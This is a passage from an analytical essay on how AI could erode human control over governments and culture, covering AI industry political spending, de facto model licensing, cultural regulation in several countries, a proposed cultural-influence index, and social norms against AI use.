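Courts matter less to this account than lawyers might expect. Chilton and Versteeg argue that organised groups can use constitutional rights even in autocracies, because rulers such as Vladimir Putin want to appear to follow the rules that keep them in power. But they also say that a government set on repression will eventually get its way. They compare rights to speed bumps because rights can slow repression, though the delay helps mainly people who use it to act.

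### What AI money bought in 2026

AI laws have to pass legislatures that AI companies are trying hard to influence. In the United States, most of the industry's election money goes through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest AI super PAC network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single set of federal rules that would override state laws. NOTUS (2026) reported that the network and its affiliated nonprofits claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of that year. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in an online tracker of political money, puts the total for the super PACs alone at $80.8 million. Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, and Brockman's wife Anna together gave $75 million of that.

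Its rival, Public First, says it wants stronger safeguards. Citation Needed's *Networks* lists Anthropic as Public First's chief funder. Meta has its own committees. Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported $45 million for one that fights state AI bills and $65 million for two others that support friendly candidates.

AI super PACs got poor results for their money. White (2026), in *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, counted $79 million of their spending across 68 seats in Congress. The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned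 on AI safety. In November, Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican in South Carolina, its largest bet on a competitive general election race. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted crypto money as well as AI money and found that the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

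This counts against the idea that AI companies can already buy the laws they want. Voters disliked the industry, and their votes still decided who won. But one election is limited reassurance. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Much of the rest went to candidates who were going to win anyway, and White sees such spending as a way to buy or reward loyalty. Both sides in New York also got their money largely from the AI industry, so AI companies and their investors were paying for the argument about how to regulate AI. The $79 million is a small sum for them, less than a thousandth of one per cent of the $14 trillion valuation implied by Sanders's plan.

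The money is harder to trace than these totals suggest. The Intercept's analysis also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this breaks federal disclosure rules.

Lobbying is cheaper than super PAC spending and attracts less attention. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report on Financial Times figures, puts OpenAI's federal lobbying spending for the first half of 2026 at $2.22 million, almost double what it had been. Anthropic's nearly tripled to $3.53 million, which is still less than Leading the Future spent on its losing candidate in South Carolina. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone. The public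 doesn't vote on lobbyists' proposals, so the anger that sank the super PACs' candidates has less effect on lobbying.

Even a company that sincerely wants regulation will tend to draft rules it finds acceptable. Anthropic, which supports regulation, had been circulating a confidential draft bill in Congress when Politico published the text in October 2026. The Next Web (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic's draft would not require licences for the people who evaluate AI models, and it would override some state laws. Anthropic said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

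Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. That test could not cover gradual disempowerment, because a ministry replacing its staff with AI is not an imminent catastrophe, even if ninety-nine others have already done so.

### Orders and requests in place of statutes

While Congress argued, the administration acted without it. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" to give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump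 Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

These episodes show that a government can still stop a powerful AI company in a day. That is evidence against the view that these companies are already beyond the state's reach.

The Trump administration's AI testing framework is less reassuring about whether citizens can control the state. A licensing statute would normally set out what a company has to prove, who decides and how to appeal. Here the rules were mostly not public, and The Information reported in November that officials wouldn't disclose them (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). A company can ask a court to review an order, but would find it much harder to appeal a request it had agreed to. Voters can't tell whether officials held back a model because it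 was dangerous or because its maker had annoyed them.

The best argument for giving officials discretion is speed, since AI models change every few months and a statute can take years to pass. But a legislature can pass a short law that lets officials act at once, then requires them to publish their reasons and defend them before a judge within, say, two weeks. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days, longer than that limit. The court test in the company's draft bill is self-serving and probably too strict, but the bill is right that the government should have to justify its actions to someone.

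Discretion also suits a government that no longer needs its people's work. If officials can permit or stop an AI company as they choose, they can use that power to bargain with the company without involving citizens.

### Would more direct democracy help?

If lawmakers listen to companies and officials act on their own, one answer is to let citizens decide more questions themselves. This looks attractive after the 2026 elections, when voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on the night the industry's candidates lost, as Stan reports. A legislature would be unlikely to do the same after a year of lobbying.

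Kulveit and colleagues are wary of turning public opinion into law more directly, because this shifts the burden from the state to culture. The government then depends more on how people form their opinions. If people get their news and advice from AI systems, whoever or whatever shapes those systems also gains influence over the law.

Suppose 46% of voters support a measure that would let the police replace most officers with drones. A burst of AI-generated stories about crime raises support to 52% for three months, and the measure passes in a referendum held during that time. If the law required a second vote a year later, the measure would fail because support would have fallen back to 46%. Elections, second chambers and constitutional courts slow decisions in a similar way, though they also delay laws that people want and urgently need.

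AI can also influence representatives. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to rely more and more on AI for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. A few hundred lawmakers who use the same two or three assistants could be easier to sway than millions of voters who don't all use the same ones.

Delay also protects only against sudden swings in opinion. If support for replacing the police rises by one point a year for ten years, because the AI assistants people talk to every day describe human officers as slow and biased, the measure will win a referendum, a second referendum and an election. No voting procedure can filter out this change, because by then most people want it.

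## Does legal control of AI's cultural influence give states power over culture?

A government could try to stop a slow, AI-driven change in opinion before it affects elections by regulating the AI systems that spread it. Kulveit and colleagues count this as another case of shifting the burden, here from culture to the state. If officials become the main judges of acceptable expression, they gain power over how citizens understand the world, including the government, and citizens lose some of their control over that government.

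Officials wouldn't need much of this power to stay in office. Suppose 48% of voters support the government, and half of all voters ask AI assistants about politics. If a change in the assistants' answers leads 5% of those who ask to switch from opposing the government to supporting it, support rises to 50.5%.

States have always influenced culture. Kulveit and colleagues mention school curricula, arts funding, national holidays and monuments, and add that all governments try to limit groups they see as extremist. But teachers, curators and editors carry out most of this work, and they can be slow to comply. A rule about the output of three or four AI models would reach most of the population without involving them.

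Leaving AI's cultural influence unregulated is also risky, because developers already decide how their assistants handle contested questions, and companies that invest heavily in advanced AI own most of the largest social media sites. Citizens can vote out a government, at least while it doesn't control what they hear about it, but they can't vote out these companies.

### From labels to manipulation

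Legal remedies differ in how much they leave to officials' judgement.

| Kind of rule | What officials have to judge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure and labelling | Whether users could tell they were dealing with AI | California's 2025 companion law |
| Limits on how companions interact | Whether the company sent reminders or let users leave | The same law, and China's 2026 rules |
| Ban on manipulation | Whether a technique distorted a choice and did harm | The EU's AI Act |
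| Diversity quota | Which category a work belongs to | France's quota for songs in French |
| Approval before release | Whether a new product is acceptable | Film censorship boards |
| Rule on viewpoint | Whether an answer reflects the right values | China's 2023 rules on generative AI |

The order is rough. An official can check a language quota by counting songs, whereas "manipulation" is open to argument.

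California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, is near the mild end. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. The text of the law, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires a company to tell users that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and to remind users it knows are minors to take a break at least every three hours. New York already had a law on companion chatbots, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes SB 243 as the first with protections tailored to minors.

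SB 243 gives officials very little power over culture. No agency approves or rejects a chatbot, and people injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law still affects content, because companies must have a protocol to prevent material about suicide and self-harm, and a company that fears lawsuits may block a teenager's conversation about Sylvia Plath.

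The EU's ban on manipulative AI leaves more to judgement. It has applied since February 2025 and covers subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead to a choice that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These conditions keep officials out of most arguments about politics and taste, but they limit what the ban can do about slow cultural change. For example, an AI companion may make its users slightly more contemptuous of their neighbours each year without ever causing a harmful decision that a regulator could identify.

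China's rules on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, contain a similar ban. According to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins, providers may not use emotional manipulation to push users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, or cater to users so much that their real relationships suffer. Minors can't have virtual partners or family members.

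The same article of the Chinese rules forbids content that violates "socialist core values" or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that contradict its own. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) lists the bans together, with subversion at the top and emotional manipulation at the bottom. The same authorities enforce the political bans and those that protect users, so a company that wants a lenient reading of the addiction rules has a reason to be strict about political content.

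The fines are small, at most about $30,000, but the authorities can order a company to stop providing its service. Providers must also submit a safety report to the provincial internet regulator before launch, and app stores must check that they have done so. This requirement is weaker than a formal licence, but it may have much the same effect on a company that wants to be in the app stores.

Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* ("Value Embedding and Procedural Defence"), compares a draft of these rules with the New York and California laws. In Xin's account, American law treats AI as a neutral tool and lets users decide how close to get to it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide, while Chinese law treats users as vulnerable and protects them partly by building values into the product.

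California has since shown that a state can strengthen protections for users without prescribing values. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Governor Newsom signed a second chatbot law in September 2026. The law, which OpenAI supported, limits how long minors can talk to chatbots and requires companies to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

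A separate law that Newsom signed the same day shows the limits of this approach, because a rule that never mentions content can still determine what a whole age group gets to read. The law requires social media companies either to stop offering features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to users under 16 or to keep those users out. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that the definition of "addictive features" is so broad that the law amounts to a ban, which would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences".

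### When a government defines neutral AI

Rules on viewpoint give officials the most direct power over culture. Article 4 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (Sidley, 2023) requires AI services to adhere to "core socialist values" and forbids them to "damage the national image". Almost any criticism of the government could break the second rule.

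The American version applies only to what the federal government buys. The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and that are neutral tools that don't favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order counts incorporating concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as part of DEI. This is hard to call neutral, because the order names only one side's ideas as dogma.

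The White House budget director's guidance for carrying out the order is milder than the order itself. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) drops the reference to DEI from the neutrality principle. It asks agencies to obtain basic documents from vendors, including a usage policy and a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model. Agencies may also ask about tests for political bias and about system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the guidance doesn't prohibit the purchase of any particular model.

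But an agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation, and the order makes the vendor pay for the model's removal. The government's power over vendors therefore depends largely on who decides that a model is biased. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, drafted a standard contract clause in 2026 that would have let the government test models against its own benchmarks. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined three other organisations in warning that the draft did not define terms such as "objectivity", so an administration could press developers to adjust their models to its politics. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the companies that also had objections.

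GSA issued its clause on 1 October, before any formal rulemaking, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reports that the clause takes effect on 19 October and includes some of the changes industry had requested. Vought's guidance requires agencies to put the two principles into new contracts in any case, at least until the guidance lapses in December 2027.

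How far this reaches the public depends on how developers comply. A company could write a special system prompt for federal customers and leave everyone else's assistant unchanged. But if the government objects to something rooted in the model's training, the company may find it cheaper to change the one model it sells to everybody. President Trump would welcome that. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) reports that when he signed the order, he urged all American companies to reject "poisonous Marxism in our technology". Users could not tell which of their assistant's answers had changed. Lessig objected to this same loss of accountability in *Rust v. Sullivan*.

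### A formula for human influence

The most detailed plan for keeping such decisions out of officials' hands comes from Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*. Because people may not notice a change in their own values, Sahoo wants protections in place before AI products reach them. The plan starts by measuring how much of a country's culture people still control, with an index built from four scores between 0 and 1:

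- Production (P) is the share of people's cultural attention that goes to work not generated by AI.
- Selection (S) is the share of decisions about what audiences see that a human can overrule, weighted by the size of the audience.
- Participation (R) is the share of people's social time that they spend with other people and not with AI.
- Diversity (D) compares the variety of AI-made culture with that of human-made culture. It divides the Shannon entropy of the first by that of the second, and can't exceed 1. Entropy is highest when works are spread evenly over many categories.

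The index is a weighted average, in which the weights add up to 1:

Index = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D

Citizens' assemblies would choose the weights. Suppose the scores are 0.7, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. With equal weights, the index is 0.725. An assembly that gave diversity a weight of 0.6, participation 0.2 and the other two 0.1 each would raise it to 0.82, although nothing in the country had changed. A government that wanted a higher index would therefore have a strong interest in who sat on the assembly.

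If any score falls by more than a set number of points within 12 months, regulators must hold a review in which the companies bear the burden of proof. Sahoo argues that cultural damage therefore can't spread undetected for more than 12 months. But if the trigger is 5 points, participation can fall by 4 points a year, or 40 points in a decade, without setting off a review. The plan also has fixed warning levels, which could catch a slow decline if the assemblies set them well.

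Measuring participation creates a different danger. Sahoo would combine surveys with device logs of how much time people spend talking to humans and to machines. The assemblies would set the privacy rules, but a government that obtained the logs could learn a lot about who its citizens talk to.

The assemblies are the strongest part of the plan. Organisers would choose members by lot, which makes it hard for a party or company to pack an assembly. Each assembly would sit in 18-month cycles. Regulators would have to follow its mandates, which courts could review for violations of fundamental rights. Indigenous peoples, linguistic minorities and other communities would have guaranteed seats according to their "cultural stake, not their electoral weight". But someone must first decide which communities exist and how large a stake each has. A government could recognise the communities it likes,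 or choose the experts who advise the members. Sahoo concedes that organised interests could capture an assembly, and relies on rotation and outside scrutiny to make this harder.

These assemblies would have enough power to be worth capturing. In Sahoo's worked example, an assembly decides whether an AI companion fits "the community's preferred structure of human relationships". A conservative majority could use that test against a companion that supports gay teenagers, and only the courts could stop it.

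Diversity floors would require AI systems to keep D above a minimum. Sahoo shows that any floor above zero prevents AI culture from collapsing into a single category, but this doesn't protect any particular culture. Suppose human culture is spread evenly over ten traditions, and a government gets AI companies to drop one and divide their output evenly among the other nine. D is then log 9 / log 10, or about 0.95, so the companies would meet even a floor of 0.9. The floor also falls if human culture becomes less varied, and Sahoo accepts that the assemblies would have to adjust for this.

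Finally, companies would need permission before releasing any new class of cultural AI. Sahoo offers a proof that a class of product does no cultural damage while it awaits permission, but this is true of any product that is kept off the market. The developer would have to show that the product is culturally safe. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which concerned a state film censorship board, the US Supreme Court instead required the censor to prove that a film was unprotected by the First Amendment and to get a prompt decision from a judge. Courts haven't settled how far this protection extends to AI output, but the reasoning applies well here, because a censor who can delay a decision can block a product without having to justify it.

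### Can neutral rules and independent regulators prevent this?

Defenders of regulation could reply that a state can avoid these problems by writing neutral rules and leaving enforcement to a body that politicians don't control. States have tested both ideas in broadcasting for decades.

From 1949 to 1987 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required broadcasters to cover controversial issues and air contrasting views. This "fairness doctrine" favoured no party, but Bill Ruder, an official in the Kennedy administration, later admitted that Democrats had used it to harass right-wing stations with complaints, hoping the cost would persuade them to stop. After the FCC dropped the rule, the share of AM radio stations with news, talk and similar formats rose from about 7% in 1987 to about 28% in 1995, according to the economists Thomas Hazlett and David Sosa. Some of that rise had other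 causes, including music moving to FM, but Ruder's account is reason enough to worry about a federal test of "ideological neutrality".

Quotas have worked better where officials only have to count to enforce them. Since 1996, at least 40% of the songs French radio stations play have had to be in French, and this hasn't given ministers much say over what the songs are about. But stations got around the rule's purpose by repeating the same few hits. In 2016 parliament stopped counting some of those plays toward the quota once ten songs made up more than half of a station's French-language airplay. An AI company could similarly meet a minimum diversity requirement with minority-language material that nobody reads.

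Counting is harder when the category is less obvious than a language. In 1991 Canada's regulator found that most songs on a Bryan Adams album weren't Canadian, largely because he had written them with a British producer. The ruling was embarrassing but fairly harmless, and the regulator changed its rules after an outcry. South Korea's military government went much further in the 1960s and 1970s. It gave film companies valuable licences to import foreign films if they made "excellent" films at home, which included anti-communist ones. Sahoo's diversity score would require someone to sort AI output by "value framework", which is closer to judging excellence than to counting songs in French.

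Independent regulators have a mixed record. Fidesz, Hungary's governing party, nominated every member of the country's Media Council after 2010, although their nine-year terms make the council look independent on paper. In 2020 the council refused to renew the licence of Klubrádió, a station critical of the government, partly because the station had filed reports on its programme quotas late. Klubrádió lost its frequency the next February and continued online. Even a rule based on counting, such as a programme quota, is dangerous if a captured regulator can take a station off the air for filing a report late.

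A government can also bypass a regulator. Poland's constitution gives a broadcasting council the job of protecting free speech and the public interest in radio and television. In December 2015 a new government passed a law that let the treasury minister appoint the heads of public television and radio directly. The constitutional court objected a year later, but the government had already replaced the heads.

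A regulator can sometimes get its way with a threat, without making a formal decision. The FCC limits how many of its members can come from one party, much like the commission in the Sanders bill, but in September 2025 its chairman, Brendan Carr, threatened action against ABC over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. ABC suspended the show within hours, then put Kimmel back on air within a week after a public backlash. An AI company that depends on the government for contracts or permission to release a model would probably give in more quickly, and the public might never hear about it.

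But legal protection can help. The political scientist Chris Hanretty compared 36 public broadcasters and found that those with stronger legal protection tended to be more independent in practice. Germany strengthened its protection after a politically dominated board at the broadcaster ZDF refused to extend the chief editor's contract. In 2014 the constitutional court ruled that politicians and other state representatives may fill no more than a third of the seats on ZDF's supervisory bodies. Many of the remaining seats go to churches, trade unions and other associations.

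For AI, that model may be safer than an assembly chosen by lot. Chilton and Versteeg found that organisations with members are good at defending rights, while randomly chosen citizens leave when their term ends and have no organisation to call on if the government ignores them. But established groups can be slow to admit newcomers, and some would have their own reasons to restrict what AI companions discuss.

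A cautious legislature could limit itself to requiring labels, restricting how AI companions interact with people, and narrowly banning manipulation, with fixed penalties and a right for citizens to sue. These rules would give the state little new power over culture, but they would also leave most of the cultural channel unprotected. Suppose everyone uses a clearly labelled assistant that never manipulates them, and over 20 years they come to share its opinions on family, religion and government. No company would have broken these rules, and a law forbidding that outcome would have to let someone in government decide which opinions people should have kept.

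## Can social norms protect human influence over culture?

A social norm can restrain people without giving an official the power to decide what everyone should think. Parents can keep small children away from AI companions, and readers can refuse to buy machine-written novels, without a regulator or a legal definition of manipulation. This is the best reason to use norms to protect the cultural channel. But these norms have to restrain people who find AI useful and often use it in private, and AI may also change what they want.

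### Why people follow norms

In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines a social norm by what people believe about each other. A rule is a social norm in a group if enough members know it and prefer to follow it as long as they believe that enough others follow it, and that enough others expect them to follow it too and may punish them if they don't. The punishment is informal and ranges from gossip to ostracism.

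A teacher might spend a weekend writing her pupils' reports herself, although a chatbot would save her the time, because she thinks her colleagues do the same and would think less of her for cheating. If she learns that half of them use a chatbot, she may start using one too, even though her own opinion of the practice hasn't changed.

Bicchieri and Xiao (2008) tested whether people's choices depend more on what they think others do or on what they think others approve of. They used a dictator game, in which one player decides how to split some money with another who has no say, and varied what the deciders believed about other deciders. When the two beliefs conflicted, beliefs about what others did predicted the deciders' choices, and beliefs about what others approved of had no significant effect. So telling teenagers that people disapprove of AI companions may achieve little if they know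 that many of their friends have one.

Some shared habits don't need a norm. *Norms in the Wild*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Bicchieri, explains that people follow a custom because each wants to, whatever the others do. Preferring human friends is mostly a custom today. Human friendship would need a norm's protection only if AI companions became so agreeable that many people preferred them.

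Norms suit culture partly because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* puts it, they can emerge "without planning or design". A poetry magazine can refuse AI-written work while a games studio welcomes it, and either can change its policy without a vote in parliament. A government can capture a regulator by appointing its members, but to control norms it would have to win over thousands of separate groups. But people can't appeal against a norm, even when a group shuns them on a false suspicion of using AI. Bicchieri also warns that harmful norms are hard to get rid of once adopted.

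### What AI has already changed

The best measurements so far are of word use. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", much more than people did. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, looked for these words in podcasts, later extending the search to 824,634 episodes of mostly unscripted talk, up to April 2026. People chatting on a podcast can't paste in a chatbot's text, so a word that becomes more common there has probably entered their own vocabulary. The team compared each word with a set of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour and whose use had followed the same path before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

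In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison level 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, 13 of them by a statistically clear margin.

The team also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot had hidden instructions to use one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 of the 496 had noticed the pattern in the chatbot's word choices.

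Picking up the word "mug" from a chatbot does no harm, and people pick up words from each other to a similar degree. But a few companies' chatbots talk to hundreds of millions of people. Yakura and colleagues simulated a network in which one speaker never changed their word. That word spread much further when the speaker was at the centre of the network, and it reached people who had never talked to the speaker.

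AI can also change how people write about their own lives. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short pieces in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for leave. Some got autocomplete suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

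The suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, average similarity rose from 0.48 to 0.54, and Indians moved towards the Americans' natural style more than Americans moved towards theirs. A program that guessed the writer's country from the leave emails was right 83% of the time without AI and 60% with it. Indians writing about Diwali without AI often described acts of worship, while those using AI tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings.

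Some of this effect is mechanical, because about half of the text in the Indians' AI-assisted pieces came from the model, and passages from one source will resemble each other. The experiment doesn't show that anyone's idea of Diwali changed. But if children mostly read about Diwali in pieces like these, they may learn the thinner version.

AI companions could affect culture more deeply, because people form many of their values by talking to each other. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. People who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but the survey doesn't show whether AI made them lonely or they turned to it because they already were.

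Few users of AI companions seem to have replaced human friends with them. About 93% of those surveyed had at least one strong in-person friendship. Even if everyone without such a friendship used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have one. Opinions of the companions vary between countries. Almost half of Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with only 12% in Poland.

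Other 2026 surveys suggest that the habit is common and starts early. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) covers a survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation. Most of the young people with a companion found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives. Chatterjee's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) describes a Common Sense Media survey in which nearly half of 9- to 12-year-olds in the United States had used a chatbot or companion.

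### Have people pushed back?

The podcasts also contain the best sign that a norm against sounding like AI can form. Use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024, then fell to 15% below its comparison level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. By then, journalists and social media users had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing.

OpenAI had also changed its models, which now used "delve" less than people do, so speakers came across it less often. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Yakura and colleagues found no general decline in the words that ChatGPT underuses. Some people seem to have stopped saying "delve" so as not to sound like a chatbot.

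It was a small victory, since "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common, perhaps because fewer people know them as AI words. People can only enforce a norm against influence they notice, and once they notice a telltale word, the developer can remove it, which makes the rest of the influence harder to see. The norm can also hurt non-native speakers who need AI's help to write formal English. Yakura and colleagues warn that words like "delve" may now make a person look less competent.

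People also judge each other for using AI at all. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann found that people trusted someone less after that person admitted using AI for their work. Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found in the same year that people expected colleagues to think them lazier and less competent for using AI, and that colleagues did. But managers who often used AI didn't penalize job candidates for using it, so this penalty may fade as AI use spreads.

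Some communities have turned their disapproval into rules. Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week of its release. In May 2023 the site's owner told its volunteer moderators to stop removing most posts that they only suspected were written by AI, because they were accusing innocent people. Many moderators went on strike, and the two sides reached a deal that August. Members of a site like this can agree on a norm, but they need the owner's permission to enforce it.

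### How many people does it take to change a norm?

A determined minority can overturn a group's norm. *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested this with ten groups. The researchers paid the 20 people in each group to agree on a linguistic norm, in this case a name (Annenberg School for Communication, *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*). Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added players who always used a different one. When these players made up less than 25% of the group, very few others switched. At 25% or more, uptake of the new name reached 72%, according to the review *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024).

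The share of a group needed to change a convention varies. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives a typical range of 20–30%, which depends partly on who meets whom and how well they remember past meetings. *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (Iacopini, Petri and colleagues, 2021) presents a model in which a very small minority can be enough under some conditions. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), AI agents played a similar game with each other, and the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the AI model and the convention.

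The result looks encouraging for campaigners, who would need to persuade only a quarter of a community to change a convention. But AI could change human conventions in the same way. The committed players in Centola's experiment were computer bots, according to the 2024 review, and a chatbot that expresses the same preferences in every conversation is rather like one of those bots.

A norm against using AI also differs greatly from a naming convention. The players in Centola's groups earned money by matching each other and had no reason to prefer one name over another. Someone who avoids AI to follow a norm gives up something useful, and could often break the norm without anyone knowing.

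Suppose using AI for a piece of work gives someone 30 units of benefit. Being found out would do them 100 units of harm if everyone they know disapproved, and proportionally less if fewer did. If others always find out, a norm against using AI holds as long as more than 30% disapprove. If others find out half the time, more than 60% have to disapprove. If others find out less than 30% of the time, the norm fails even when everybody disapproves. If better AI raises the benefit to 60 units, more than 60% have to disapprove even when others always find out.

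The first people to follow a new norm may suffer the most for it. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* describes this problem as common even when everyone has a reason to change. Some American parents avoid it by signing the "Wait Until 8th" pledge, a promise not to give their child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, when most children are 13 or 14. The pledge takes effect only once ten families in the same grade at the school have signed, so no child has to be the only one without a smartphone.

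A similar pledge might work for AI companions. This idea fits Bicchieri's work on child marriage, where telling families the benefits of waiting usually isn't enough. They also need to see that people whose opinions matter to them, such as other families in the village, will accept the change.

### Would people notice what they had lost?

Sahoo raises a more basic problem: culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it. People know when they have lost a job, but if AI gradually changes what they find beautiful or worth having, they may experience the change as their own taste. Sahoo calls cultural disempowerment "self-concealing" and concludes that boycotts, public comment and elections aren't enough to stop it. The same objection applies to norms, because people who come to prefer AI friends will have little reason to disapprove of others who have them.

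The experiment with "mug" and "cup" gives this some support, since hardly anyone noticed what the chatbot was doing. Age may matter too, because today's nine-year-olds will probably judge their children's AI companions by what they grew up with.

But Sahoo defines cultural capture partly by people's inability to recognise it, so by definition captured people don't notice it. The definition doesn't show whether AI's actual influence goes that far. With "delve" it didn't, because people noticed the word and its use began to fall less than two years after ChatGPT's release.

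In Bicchieri's theory, a norm rests on what people believe about each other, so it can outlast a change in their private tastes. If most readers secretly came to enjoy AI-written novels, but each thought the others would look down on them for it, the norm against such novels could survive for years. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. It can also preserve a bad situation. For example, every teenager in a class might want to spend less time with AI companions but assume that the others are happy with the time they spend.

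The history of smoking is probably the best evidence against Sahoo's pessimism. Nicotine changes what people want, and tobacco companies spent decades making cigarettes look glamorous. Yet the share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in 1965 to about 12% in 2022, and lighting a cigarette in a restaurant, once normal, now seems rude. About two-thirds of American smokers say they want to quit. People can want something and wish they didn't, and they could feel that way about an AI companion.

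Smoking was an easier case than AI, though. Lung cancer was a measurable harm that didn't depend on anyone's taste. Smoke also bothered bystanders, which gave them a reason to complain, whereas a private chat with an AI bothers nobody. Governments reinforced the norms by taxing cigarettes, restricting advertising and banning smoking indoors. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* describes such laws as catalysts that themselves result from changing attitudes and growing social pressure. The change still took decades, which may be too slow for AI.

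People who want to protect culture need data like the cancer statistics. Yakura and colleagues could detect ChatGPT's influence only because they had recordings from before its release. Researchers could also track how many close friends people have, whom they ask for advice and how they describe their own festivals, while many adults who grew up without AI are still alive for comparison. Sahoo's index would include some of this data for regulators, but universities could publish it without giving anyone power over culture. People would still decide for themselves what to value, and those who dislike the change would have a chance to object before they get used to it.

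### What does it cost to avoid AI?

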